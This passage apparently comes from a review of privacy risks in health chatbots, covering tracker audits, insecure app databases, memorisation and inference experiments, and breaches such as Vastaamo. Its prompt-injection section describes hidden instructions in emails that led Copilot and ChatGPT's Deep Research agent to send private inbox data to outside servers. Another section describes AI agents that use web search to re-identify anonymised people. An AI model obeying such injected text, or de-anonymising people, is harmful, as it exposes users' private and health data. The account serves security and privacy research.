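Seven of the 42 sites were for health or emotional support, and on these the researchers typed a message about anxiety symptoms and medication. Only one of the seven, iAsk's companion mode, is on Bekos and colleagues' list of leaking sites, although they write as though several health sites passed on such messages. iAsk sent Google the conversation title, the full message and the user's email address. The other six sent no conversation content in these tests. Seven sites are too few to support a general claim about health chatbots, but 13 of the 25 general chatbots sent titles or messages, and far more people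 use general chatbots for health questions.

In May, ChatGPT's site sent conversation titles to Meta and users' email addresses to Google. OpenAI removed the trackers during the study, as did xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. After the researchers contacted the companies, TheLawGPT, a legal chatbot, changed a setting to stop its leak, and six others acknowledged the message or passed it on to their staff.

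Bekos's team also showed that short audits can miss leaks. When they examined nine of the sites action by action, six sent the title or message as soon as the user submitted a question, but all nine did so when the user returned to an earlier conversation. Jazlan's team submitted one question to each chatbot and stopped when the answer was complete, so it would have missed the later leaks.

Neither study tested a phone app, so both are limited as evidence about health apps. Bekos's team accepted every request for tracking consent and connected only from the eastern United States, so a European who refuses cookies might have less data shared. In Jazlan's study, the private or temporary modes that some chatbots offer sent no conversation text or identity details to outside companies.

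### Security flaws in 16 health chatbots

Auditors look for security flaws as well as trackers. Wairimu and Iwaya (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots*, examined 16 Android chatbots for medical, mental-health and fitness use in early 2025. The least installed had about a thousand installs, and two had more than 10 million. They withheld the apps' names for legal reasons, so users cannot check whether a particular app is affected.

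Wairimu and Iwaya's most serious finding was that three apps kept data in online databases that anyone with the web address could read. The databases ran on Firebase, a Google service widely used to store app data, and the developers had not required a login. One of the three apps had more than a million installs. In another, the open database contained questions to the chatbot and its answers, along with access keys and details of users' devices. The researchers could not tell whether the conversations came from real people or from the developer's own tests. The same mistake has exposed real users' data elsewhere.

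Three of the 16 apps (19%) had open databases, but because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from about 7% to 43%. Open databases could therefore be fairly rare among health chatbots or very common. Even that range assumes a random sample, and these apps came from the top of Google Play's search results. The finding on trackers is firmer, since 15 of the 16 apps contained at least one, which gives a range of about 72% to 99%.

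The other flaws vary a good deal in importance:

- Ten apps could be installed on Android 7.0 or older, which no longer gets security updates. This puts some users at risk, but it also lets people with old phones use the app, and those phones are unsafe whatever is installed on them.
- Five apps encrypted data in a way that can let an attacker recover the text if the app or its server reveals whether a tampered message decrypted properly. MobSF flags the encryption setting without testing whether such an attack would work.
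- One or two apps used a weaker method, ECB, which turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of code and so reveals patterns.
- Six or seven apps had left on a debugging feature that lets someone inspect the web pages shown inside the app, normally from a computer connected to the phone.

The counts in the last two items are uncertain because the percentages in the paper's text imply one more app than its tables list. Wairimu and Iwaya also report that 25% of the apps, or four, allowed unencrypted connections, but their table of manifest problems lists two. The figure of four makes sense only if it includes two apps from a separate check. In those two, the setting mainly covered addresses that developers use for testing on their own computers, which is untidy but not dangerous in itself. One app was a real concern because its settings allowed unencrypted connections to the server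 that handled its users' data.

Automatic tools also raise false alarms. Three other apps failed MobSF's test for unencrypted traffic, but the researchers checked by hand and found that all three were using encryption. This is a good reason to trust the findings they confirmed by hand, such as the open databases, more than those taken only from a scan.

Running the apps was harder than scanning them. Three would not run in the test environment, and seven of the remaining 13 crashed frequently. The tests still found trackers the scan had missed. One app had six trackers in its code but contacted 14 when it ran, including the advertising firms Criteo and Taboola. Advertising code can bring in other advertisers while an app is running, which would explain the difference.

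The smallest app in the sample had the most trackers in its code, 15, although its policy mentioned only the payment firm Stripe and Google's services. Wairimu and Iwaya attribute this count to the code scan in their results but to analysis of the running app in their discussion. Only analysis of the running app would show that it had contacted the companies behind the trackers. In contrast to that app, the only one without a detected tracker disclosed Google Analytics in its policy.

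One of the two most popular apps sent users' names, email addresses and locations to Braze, a company that delivers push notifications. The developer disclosed this in the app's policy, but it is still a lot of data to share for sending reminders.

Four developers acknowledged the researchers' reports. One traced the debugging problem to an outdated component from another company and promised to remove it. Wairimu and Iwaya did not check afterwards whether any of the four had fixed anything.

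### Larger audits

Researchers found the same kinds of problems in health apps before most of them had chatbots. In 2019, Kit Huckvale and colleagues reported that 29 of the 36 apps for depression and quitting smoking whose traffic they intercepted sent data to Google or Facebook. In 2022, Leonardo Iwaya, a co-author of the chatbot study, led an audit of 27 mental-health apps that found passwords and keys stored in their code. Georgiou's team found a similar problem in Rocky four years later.

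The best-known large audit is *Mobile health and privacy* (Gioacchino Tangari and colleagues, BMJ, 2021), which examined more than 15,000 free Android health apps. About 88% contained code that could collect user data, but only about 4% sent any in the researchers' tests. Apps contain a lot of code that never runs, which explains some of the difference, but the method also contributes. In *Bad Diagnosis*, Myers, De Carli and colleagues (2026) point out that Tangari's team could not read traffic protected by certificate pinning or recognise identifiers that an app had scrambled before sending. They also criticise the choice of apps, noting that in their own sample only 71.5% of the apps in Google Play's two health categories were really health apps.

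Myers and colleagues collected 10,688 free Android health apps in spring 2024. They report that 69% request at least one permission unrelated to the app's purpose and that nearly 93% do not ask for consent.

For the first, the team trained a language model to read an app's store description and predict which permissions its features would need. Any other permission counted as excessive. About half the apps had an unexplained camera permission and 35% an unexplained microphone permission. But store descriptions are advertisements and don't list everything an app does. A clinic's app that offers video appointments without mentioning them in the store would count as requesting excessive permissions. One of the paper's examples is a step counter with more than 163 million downloads that requests access to call logs and contacts. That may be excessive, but an app that works with a smartwatch can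 need both to show who is calling. The 69% is best read as the share of apps that request permissions a user wouldn't expect from the store description.

For the second figure, the researchers started each app on a test phone, waited 12 seconds, took a screenshot and searched it for words about consent. Two-thirds of the apps crashed or would not run. Of the 3,599 that ran, 253 displayed such words. This method would count an app as never asking for consent if it first asked on its second screen or when the user created an account.

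Apps also need consent only for certain uses of data. Among the 3,346 apps without a consent screen, the researchers found 249 (about 7%) that collected the phone's advertising identifier, though the paper elsewhere gives a count of 356. The case against these apps is the strongest. The test ended before anyone created an account or entered health information, so it may have missed much of what the other apps collect. Even so, the paper's statement that nearly 93% of apps directly violate rules such as the GDPR is stronger than its evidence supports.

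Only 18 of the 253 apps that asked for consent collected an identifier that the consent text left out, and in 17 cases it was the advertising identifier. Popular apps had fewer unexplained permissions, with an average of 1.2 for apps with more than a million installs and 2.8 for those with fewer than 10,000. The top 5% of apps account for 92% of downloads, so counting every app equally makes the typical user's situation look worse than it is.

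Scanner results need to be read with even more caution. In *Your Doctor is Spying on You*, Stevenson and Das (2025) ran three automatic tools on Android health apps from a sample of 272. One tool reported an average of 44 "critical" and 2,194 "high" severity problems per app in the 95 apps it scanned. These counts mostly reflect how often code matches a rule, and thousands of warnings per app are too many to check by hand.

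Stevenson and Das also report that 73 apps send text messages without declaring the permission, but Android blocks messages from apps that have not declared it in their manifest. More likely, the apps contain unused code, perhaps from an outside component, that could send a message if it had permission. A more plausible and more serious finding from the same scans is that 22 of the 272 apps were set to accept any security certificate, which would let someone who controlled the network read their traffic.

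Georgiou and colleagues describe a study of 1,548 Android health and fitness apps by Aniketh Girish and colleagues, due in 2027. According to their description, the study finds that 57% of the apps send health data to other companies along with a persistent identifier. It also finds that apps exchange health records through linked accounts, for example when a user connects a running app to a diet app. This exchange happens outside Android's permission system, so a list of permissions would not reveal it.

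### The shortage of iPhone audits

Of the phone audits of health apps described above, only the 2019 study by Huckvale and colleagues included iPhone apps. The others covered only Android. Android apps are easy to download and unpack, but Apple encrypts the apps in its store, so researchers generally need an iPhone with its built-in restrictions removed to read the code. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues did this work for about 24,000 apps of all kinds, not health apps specifically, split between the two systems, and found widespread tracking on both. *Exploring the Far Side of Mobile Health* (Dehling, Gao and colleagues, 2015) covered health apps in both stores, but relied on information from the store pages and did not test the apps.

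The Android results may not carry over to iPhones. Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before reading the phone's advertising identifier, which should make it harder to link a person's use of a therapy app to their use of a shopping app. An iPhone version can also contain different trackers. The shortage of iPhone audits matters especially for the newest products, because Health in ChatGPT reached iPhones four months before Android phones.

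## Laboratory tests of the AI models

Audits can trace a message to the app company's server but can't show what happens inside the model that answers it. To find out what a model can reveal, researchers either train one on records they hold or give a commercial model text about people whose details they already know, then compare its output with the facts. Their results are more exact than an audit's but apply only to the set-up they built, and some of these set-ups are very different from the chatbots people use.

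### Memorisation

A language model learns by predicting the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. After each prediction, the training process adjusts the model to make the right token more likely next time. General patterns of English are enough to predict most passages, but they can't predict which date of birth goes with a particular name, so the model can only get better at that passage by storing it, which is called memorisation. Memorisation is more likely when text is repeated, and clinical notes contain a lot of repeated text because doctors often copy the last visit's note into the new one.

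In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce people's names and contact details from its training text. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues did the same with ChatGPT, so memorisation also occurs in products. In both studies the recovered text came from the web, not from medical records.

The usual test for memorization gives a model the opening of a training document, lets it continue, and counts how much of the continuation matches the original for at least 30 tokens in a row, or a little over 20 words. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, ran this test on a version of Meta's Llama 3 that they had trained further on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospitals. The training raised the share of patients whose condition was the model's first diagnosis from 48.6% to 54.8%, but it also led the model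 to reproduce 3,192 identifiers from the records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names are probably doctors', since the paper's example is a radiology report signed by a doctor.

The share of matching text rose from 2% when the model was given the first 50 tokens of a record to 28% when it was given the first 500. A copy of Llama that had never seen the records still scored 7% on the 500-token openings, presumably because hospital notes use many stock phrases. Stopping the training early would not have solved the problem, because in a related model memorisation had already risen sharply by the third or fourth pass through the records, while diagnosis kept improving until the seventh.

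An attacker who has the opening of a patient's note already knows a good deal about the patient, so Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested what people who know less could learn. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a freely available model, on 378,035 notes from 192 American family practices, leaving the patients' names in, and then asked it to write notes about particular patients. When they gave it only age, gender, marital status, job and number of children, about 5% of the output matched the patient's real notes. When they gave it the name, date of birth, latest visit date, doctor and practice location, 96% of the outputs contained at least one copied passage, and these outputs drew on almost three different notes on average.

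The team also tested whether the outputs revealed sensitive diagnoses. In the table, 0.5 means that the output separated patients with and without the diagnosis no better than chance, and 1 means that it separated them perfectly.

| What the attacker knows | Abortion | HIV | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, family and job | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| The same, plus name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
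| The same, plus name and some medicines | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Name, date of birth and latest appointment | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| The same, plus the reason for the visit | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

A model might score well by guessing from age and sex, so Ronaghi's team repeated the test on similar patients whose notes the model had not trained on. When given the appointment details, the model scored an average of 0.22 higher across six diagnoses for patients in its training data than for the similar patients. When given less information, it scored almost the same for both groups.

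These scores overstate the risk to an ordinary patient. They count only outputs that mentioned the diagnosis, which were about a third of the outputs for abortion and HIV. Nearly half of the tested patients had the diagnosis in question, so a positive output would be wrong more often in a normal practice, where HIV is rare. The researchers also trained the model only on patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, to approximate the worst case. And 36% of the copied tokens were template text, such as a list of symptoms the patient did not have.

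A model can guess a patient's diagnosis correctly from medical knowledge, without having memorized the patient's record. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained on coded hospital records instead of written notes. Given only a patient's age and sex, the model revealed little. Given 50 codes from the patient's record, it scored between 0.72 and 0.75 on infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness. One of its HIV predictions followed a lab result that would also make a doctor suspect HIV. The researchers were more suspicious when the model predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record mentioned little except falls. But heavy drinkers do fall, and it's hard to tell from one case whether the model memorized the patient's record or inferred alcohol abuse from the falls. Ronaghi's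 comparison group is a better way to find out.

Neither experiment tested a consumer chatbot. Ronaghi's model lacked the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. That training might suppress copying, or it might make the model more likely to answer questions about a patient. Companies also promise not to train on connected records, although OpenAI's current promise does not cover replies that quote them. The closest real case would be a hospital or vendor that trained a model on identifiable notes and gave its staff access. A billing clerk with an appointment list might then be able to learn about a patient's abortion without having the authority to look it up.

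### Inference

A model can also infer facts about a user that the user never wrote and that were never in its training data. It has learned which facts tend to go together, so if someone mentions checking their blood sugar before driving and keeping juice in the glovebox, it will probably conclude that they take insulin. Deleting the person's name does not prevent this, because the inference does not depend on the name. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond PII* that tools for removing names, email addresses and phone numbers protect only what people type, not what a model can infer from it. Their tests covered traits such as age, income and location, but not health.

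In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tested what an AI model could infer about people from simulated mental health conversations. They took 240 profiles from a US government health survey and had Anthropic's Claude play each person in a chat about a difficult period, with instructions to treat personal details as private. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profile. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 each finished chat and asked it to infer 21 traits of the person.

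It found evidence for about nine traits per chat, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. In 239 of the 240 chats, it correctly identified at least one sensitive mental-health trait. When it guessed whether the person had children, it was right 93% of the time, but its guesses about occupation were right only 65% of the time. Wang's team also reports 94.3% accuracy when any one of three guesses may be right. This figure is less useful because one trait is a distress scale with only three levels, so three guesses almost always include the right level.

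The experiment does not separate what the simulated users stated from what the model deduced. A user who writes "my therapist thinks I should rest" has stated that they have a therapist, but this counts the same as a deduction from vague remarks about sleep. Claude's characters also talked about their mental health more than real people do. GPT-5.4 could estimate how depressed the person was from 86% of the simulated chats, compared with 27% of transcripts from real counselling sessions. However, it could infer the person's sex from only 25% of the simulated chats and 86% of the real sessions. Physical illness came up in only one chat, so the study is evidence about mental health and family circumstances, not about diabetes or cancer.

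A product could do the same with little extra technical work, since GPT-5.4 is a commercial model and the researchers simply asked it for the traits, but the experiment does not show that any company profiles its users this way. The closest evidence from a product concerns ChatGPT's memory. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined this feature using 179,057 conversations, dating up to February 2026, donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI classifier found personal health information in 21% of the conversations, though most of it was background such as age or occupation in a health question, or details of diet and exercise.

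ChatGPT had saved 7,051 memories for 766 of these people. Zaman and Hoque's classifier labelled 135 of them as recording a stigmatised condition. One example, with identifying details altered, was that the user "undergoes outpatient medication-assisted treatment for opioid use disorder". The classifier also labelled 41% of the memories as containing health information, but this figure is probably too high. It gave 5,760 of the 7,051 memories its lowest risk score, so it rated more than half of the memories it had counted as health information as posing no privacy risk.

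More than 95% of the memories followed a message in which the user had not asked ChatGPT to remember anything. The researchers detected requests by searching for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages, so they will have missed some, but probably too few to change this result. OpenAI's help page at the time stressed that users were in control and could teach ChatGPT something new by telling it. The figures describe an older design. OpenAI has since introduced a memory system that builds a picture of the user in the background from many conversations and, if anything, relies less on users' requests.

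Most of these memories seem to restate what people wrote. So Zaman and Hoque showed that a product stores health details without being asked to, but the evidence that models can deduce details people didn't state still comes mainly from laboratory tests.

### Re-identification

Re-identification means linking a text without a name to the person it describes. An attacker collects the clues left in the text, searches for people who fit them, and checks the candidates. In 2000 Latanya Sweeney showed that a postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Her work influenced the list of identifiers that HIPAA's safe-harbor method removes. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the method works on doctors' notes.

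Researchers collected 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital, and removed the identifiers with a standard tool. They then trained a small language model to predict six facts from the de-identified notes: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and whether they lived in a richer or poorer area, and the year and month of the note. The model got the sex right more than 99.7% of the time. On a scale where 50 is chance, it scored 78 at predicting the borough, close to the 83 it scored with the identifiers left in. Predicting the borough from the diagnosis alone gave a score of 59. The paradox in the paper's title is that a note with no trace of where and how the patient lives would also have lost much of its medical content.

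To identify a person from these facts, Jiang's team looked up everyone in the patient database who matched the predictions and picked one at random. At best this found the right patient 0.34% of the time, or about once in 300 attempts. That is 37 times better than guessing the most common answer for each fact, but the attacker would not know which of the 300 picks was correct. The attacker would also need the complete patient list, including when people visited, which few outsiders have. The team estimated that a similar rate would expose more than 800,000 Americans in cities, but this assumes the attacker has such a list for all of them. However, the predicting model was of a type from 2018, and an attacker with social media and a current model could do better.

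Newer models can search the web to identify people. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which an AI asked professionals how they use AI. Within weeks, Li (2026) used ordinary AI models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*). Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) then named 11 of 33 scientists, nine of them correctly as far as they could tell (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). Each attempt in their web-search experiments cost $1 to $4.

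The scientists were easier to identify because they described research they had published. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports verifiable evidence of the speaker's identity in 53 of the 1,250 interviews. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, confirmed 43 matches, or 3.4%. The counts differ partly because Anthropic has not released the real names, so researchers have to judge each match themselves.

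To get around this, Wen and Li generated 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. The best models named 47% to 48% of them. For six of the model set-ups, guesses marked as highly confident were right at least 89% of the time, so an attacker would know which to act on, unlike in the NYU experiment. Masking the names of people, places and organisations did not help much. In a sample of interviews that the models could identify, at least one model still succeeded on 85% after masking.

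None of these interviews were about health. A search engine can find a scientist's papers but usually not a patient's symptoms, so the re-identification rate for most health chats is probably well below 3.4%. It could be much higher for someone with a rare disease who blogs about it. The risk also depends on who gets the text. A vendor that de-identifies a hospital's chats may pass them to people with all the tools these researchers had.

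### Prompt injection

When a chatbot answers a question, the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message, any connected records and any web page it has opened as one long text. Developers label the parts and train the model to follow instructions in only some of them, but nothing reliably stops it from following instructions in the others. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by hiding an instruction in a web page, email or document, and the model treats it as though the user had written it.

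The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in 2025 that an assistant becomes dangerous when it has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. A chatbot that holds someone's medical records and reads web pages meets the first two conditions, and may meet the third if it can open links or send messages.

Researchers who study medical systems have mostly tested whether injected text leads to bad advice. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) warns of risks to patient confidentiality and of planted text that sounds clinical and changes a treatment decision. *MPIB* (2026), a set of medical test cases, includes instructions hidden in documents, such as a fake update to a clinical guideline, and measures whether the model's answer is still safe. Ro Woon Lee and colleagues reported in JAMA Network Open in December 2025 that injected text changed the medical advice of three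 small commercial models in 94% of trials.

*The Model Knows Better* (2026) describes a defence in which a checking model compares each interpretation in a patient's record with the recorded observations. This defence cannot catch an injection that alters the observations themselves, such as a lab value. The test records came from exam questions and benchmarks, which are shorter and tidier than real patient files.

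Security firms have demonstrated data leaks in real products, though not with medical records. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak information from the recipient's files and messages without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. In September Radware described a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that can search the web and a connected Gmail account. While the agent worked on an ordinary request, a hidden instruction in one email led it to send personal details from the inbox to Radware's server. OpenAI had fixed the flaw before Radware published.

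Each of these fixes closed one route. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

The risk to health data depends largely on how often a conversation includes both a user's records and text from outside sources. OpenAI's July redesign made this more likely, because ChatGPT can now use connected records while reading websites. If the user has chosen "always allow", it does so without asking first. The always-on "dots" add to the risk because the user may not be there to notice that something has gone wrong.

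## Breaches, leaks and court-ordered disclosure

Health conversations have mostly reached outsiders in simpler ways than the attacks researchers try in laboratories. A company leaves a database open, a share button puts a chat on the public web, or a judge orders a company to keep logs its users have deleted. The case with the best-documented harm involved therapists' notes on a badly protected server, and no AI.

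### The Vastaamo theft

Vastaamo was a private psychotherapy company with 25 centres in Finland, and it also treated patients on behalf of the public health system. Its patient database held names, addresses, social security numbers and therapists' notes from individual sessions.

In April 2024 a Finnish district court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki, a hacker with a record going back to his teens, of stealing Vastaamo's database in November 2018. According to the charges, which appear in the court's judgment (Länsi-Uudenmaan käräjäoikeus, *Tuomio R 23/3965*, 2024), he scanned the internet for servers with open ports and missing or easily guessed passwords. Vastaamo's was one of them, and he logged in with someone else's user name and downloaded the records of about 33,000 people. Kivimäki has denied the attack throughout.

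Vastaamo's patients did not learn of the breach for almost two years, though the company could have told them much sooner. *Administrative fine imposed on psychotherapy centre Vastaamo for data protection violations* (2022), a notice from the Finnish regulator that the European Data Protection Board republished, concludes that Vastaamo must have known by March 2019 that patient data had disappeared and that an outsider might have it. The company took about 18 months to notify the regulator, although the GDPR allows only 72 hours. The regulator judged the silence intentional and fined Vastaamo €608,000, but the company had gone bankrupt by then, and fines are paid last in a bankruptcy.

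The Vastaamo breach became public because the thief tried to extort money. On 28 September 2020 he emailed the company and demanded 40 bitcoin, then worth €366,000. It did not pay, so he published 100 patient records a day on 21 and 22 October. On 23 October he started a script that would have continued at that rate, but a command in it published the whole database at once. A day later he emailed patients and demanded €200 in cryptocurrency to keep their records off the internet, or €500 if they missed the 24-hour deadline. About 20 people paid, although their records had already been published.

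### What it did to the patients

Tiina Parikka received a polite email from someone who had two years of her therapist's notes. "It was a suffocating feeling," she told the BBC, whose report was republished by the Fijian broadcaster FBC News as *From teenage cyber-thug to Europe’s most wanted* (2024). She said fraudsters had since used the stolen data to target some of the victims.

According to the same report, Jenni Raiskio, a lawyer for 2,600 of the victims, said at the trial that her firm had heard from people whose relatives had taken their own lives after the records went online. This secondhand account gives no number of deaths and cannot establish what caused each one, particularly among people who were already in therapy. The appeal judges, however, found that the crimes had caused exceptional harm to a large number of especially vulnerable people, according to The Record's *Finland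 issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*.

The Vastaamo notes also mentioned people other than patients. *Cybersecurity*, a 2023 paper on digital mental health, points out that therapy records can name an abuser or list a relative as an emergency contact, so a leak can endanger people who never saw the therapist. The paper also lists psychological harms (anger, anxiety, fear, isolation and embarrassment), drawn from research on victims of computer crime in general. The list is a reasonable guide to what Vastaamo's patients felt, but it is not based on measurements of them.

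Under the rules in the State Treasury's *Victims of the Vastaamo data breach*, victims can claim state compensation for the distress of extortion or attempted extortion, but not for the theft or publication of their notes. More than 24,000 people reported receiving a demand. Several thousand others in the database may have no claim for distress, although some of them probably received an emailed demand and didn't report it.

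Awards for extortion normally range from €500 to €2,000, less a standard deduction of €220. Someone who wants more than €1,000 has to ask the police for a document showing what the database held about them and send it to the Treasury, or accept an assessment without it. Seeking the higher award therefore usually means letting another stranger see the notes. Awards do not cover the cost of blocking credit applications or replacing bank cards. Kaleva's *Vakuutusoikeus korotti yli kymmenen Vastaamo-uhrin kärsimyskorvauksia* (2026) reported that Finland's Insurance Court raised 11 awards by €500 each on appeal in June 2026 and dismissed 15 other appeals.

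In February 2026 the Court of Appeal increased Kivimäki's sentence from six years and three months to six years and 11 months, one month below the maximum. The court had released him during the appeal because of the time he had already spent in custody, and his lawyer said he was abroad by the time of the ruling. Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026) reported that in July the Supreme Court refused to hear his case and the police declared him wanted. According to MTV Uutiset, a Finnish news service, he counts as a first-time offender and serves only half the sentence. He has served about two years and seven months, so he has less than a year left.

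Vastaamo's former chief executive received a suspended sentence in 2023 for failing to protect the data, but the Court of Appeal acquitted him on 18 December 2025. Hård af Segerstad writes in *From GDPR Compliance Failure to Criminal Offence* that the judgment raises fundamental questions about when a failure under the GDPR becomes a crime.

A therapy chatbot's log would probably reveal more than these notes did, because it contains the patient's own sentences rather than a therapist's summary. Whether leaking it would do as much harm depends on what other data is stored with it. Kivimäki could blackmail thousands of people because the database included their contact details, and most chat apps hold at least an email address.

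### Databases left open

In the following cases, researchers found health conversations that anyone with some technical skill could have read. They could determine which data was exposed but not whether anyone had already stolen it.

*Online AI Mental Health and Addiction Treatment Provider Exposed Patient Data* (Fowler, 2024) described a database that had no password and belonged to Confidant Health, an American company that offers AI-supported treatment for mental illness and addiction. *Confidant Health Data Breach* (Bîzgă, 2024) reported that the database contained 126,276 files and 1.7 million log entries. The files included psychiatric intake notes, details of drug and alcohol use, and audio and video of therapy sessions. SC Media's *Misconfiguration exposes Confidant Health's mental health records* reported that some files had their own passwords and that the company secured the database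 within an hour. Fowler counted files, so the only indication of how many patients were affected is the phrase "thousands of records".

In October 2025 the news site Cybernews reported that two AI companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left more than 43 million messages and 600,000 images and videos open to anyone with the right link. About 400,000 people had used the apps, mostly for romantic or sexual conversation. These are not health apps, but people also discuss their bodies and moods with AI companions.

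The largest case came early in 2026 and involved Chat & Ask AI, a general chatbot app that claims more than 50 million users. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reported that a researcher who goes by Harry could read about 300 million of the app's messages, from more than 25 million people. The messages included requests for help with suicide. According to Fox News, Harry checked the scale by analysing a smaller sample. The totals are therefore one researcher's figures, though 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* also drew on emails about the exposure.

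The fault lay in how the app used Firebase, the Google service behind the open databases in Wairimu and Iwaya's audit. Firebase lets developers restrict a database to "authenticated" users, but with the default settings almost anyone can become an authenticated user of an app, so that restriction alone gives little protection. Developers also need to add a rule that lets each user open only their own records.

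Chat & Ask AI is a "wrapper" that forwards messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whichever the user picks. Nobody broke into those three companies. The much smaller firm behind the app kept its own copy of every chat, so people who chose the app because they trusted the model were relying on that firm's security.

According to 404 Media's *App for Quitting Porn Leaked Users' Masturbation Habits*, a researcher could read data, including written confessions, on more than 600,000 users of a self-help app, 100,000 of whom identified as minors. The founder denied any exposure and suggested that the researcher had faked the data the reporter saw. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the only complete evidence is in the company's logs.

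### Chats that users published by accident

In the summer of 2025 thousands of people found that search engines could show their chatbot conversations to strangers. No one had broken in.

ChatGPT lets users share a conversation by creating a link to it. For a time, users creating a link could also tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". A line in smaller type explained that the chat could then appear in web searches. On 30 July Fast Company reported that a Google search for part of the link address brought up nearly 4,500 conversations, some about addiction, abuse and mental health. OpenAI withdrew the option the next day and asked search engines to remove the pages, but 404 Media later reported that a researcher had already collected almost 100,000 of the conversations.

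The chatbot Grok's share button created a public page that search engines could list, with no tick-box or warning for users. Forbes found in August that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, including medical and psychological questions. Meta's AI app had a feed of other people's chats, and in June reporters found users posting questions there about their health and legal troubles, apparently without realising the posts were public.

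ChatGPT users bear some responsibility for the exposure of their shared chats, because the "discoverable" tick-box was off by default. But someone who shares a chat about panic attacks with a sister has only the sister in mind, and the word "discoverable" means little to people who don't work on websites. Grok gave users no notice.

Most of the pages carried no name, but many could still be traced to a person because people had pasted in a CV or described their workplace. The techniques that Wen and Li used on interviews would work on these texts too.

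### Court orders for chat logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to see what ChatGPT had written for users, to show that it reproduces their work. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output it would otherwise have deleted.

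OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of its deletion. The order suspended this until 26 September 2025, with different effects for different users:

| The conversation | Did the order make OpenAI keep it? |
|---|---|
| A ChatGPT chat that the user never deleted | No change; OpenAI already had it |
| A chat that OpenAI had erased before the order | No, it was gone |
| A chat that the user deleted while the order was in force | Yes |
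| A "temporary" chat from the same months | Yes |
| A message to a therapy app that used OpenAI's ordinary developer service | Yes |
| The same message, if the app company had a "zero data retention" agreement | No |
| A chat in a company's or university's ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu account | No |

The fifth row is the least obvious. Someone who wrote to a therapy app in June 2025 may not have known that OpenAI supplied its model, or that a court order in a copyright case required OpenAI to keep the message. OpenAI stored the preserved data separately and let only a small legal and security team access it. OpenAI still has some of that data because it did not have to destroy what it had preserved when the order ended.

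A second dispute was about which chat logs OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. It then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, arguing that more than 99.99% were irrelevant. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Stein reasoned that ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose calls the police secretly record.

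OpenAI estimated in January 2026 that more than 5% of messages to ChatGPT concerned health care. If the share was similar in the earlier period, the sample contains roughly a million conversations that touch on somebody's health. A person's chance of being in the sample depends on how much they used ChatGPT. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, which fits the judge's description of "tens of billions", each had a one in 1,000 chance of being included, and a person with 500 conversations had about a 40% chance that at least one was.

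Giving the chat logs to the publishers' side does much less harm than a leak, because the recipients are lawyers and experts looking for newspaper articles, and a protective order limits who can see the logs and for what purpose. The order protects users more than removing names does, since a conversation's other identifying details largely remain. The publishers had a fair argument for access, because they could hardly prove what ChatGPT reproduces without seeing its output. OpenAI had commercial reasons to resist as well as its users' privacy to defend. Users had no say, and Wang rejected one user's request to join the case.

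American federal courts have protected conversations with a psychotherapist since *Jaffee v. Redmond* in 1996, so a party to a lawsuit usually cannot demand them. Conversations with a chatbot have no equivalent protection. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2025 that a court could require the company to produce a user's most sensitive chats.

Criminal investigators can also obtain stored conversations with a warrant. In 2022 police in Nebraska obtained Facebook messages in which a mother and her 17-year-old daughter discussed abortion pills. Both later went to jail, the mother for a two-year term. A chatbot company that stores readable text would have to comply with a valid warrant too, so the reliable defence is not to keep such text.

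### When the company fails

Stored conversations are also an asset that creditors may want. Character.AI, the companion platform that hosts the "Psychologist" character in Sobowale's study, filed for bankruptcy protection in mid-October 2026. Phillips warns in *The Ticker Tape* that its users' conversations, including some from children, could be sold or licensed.

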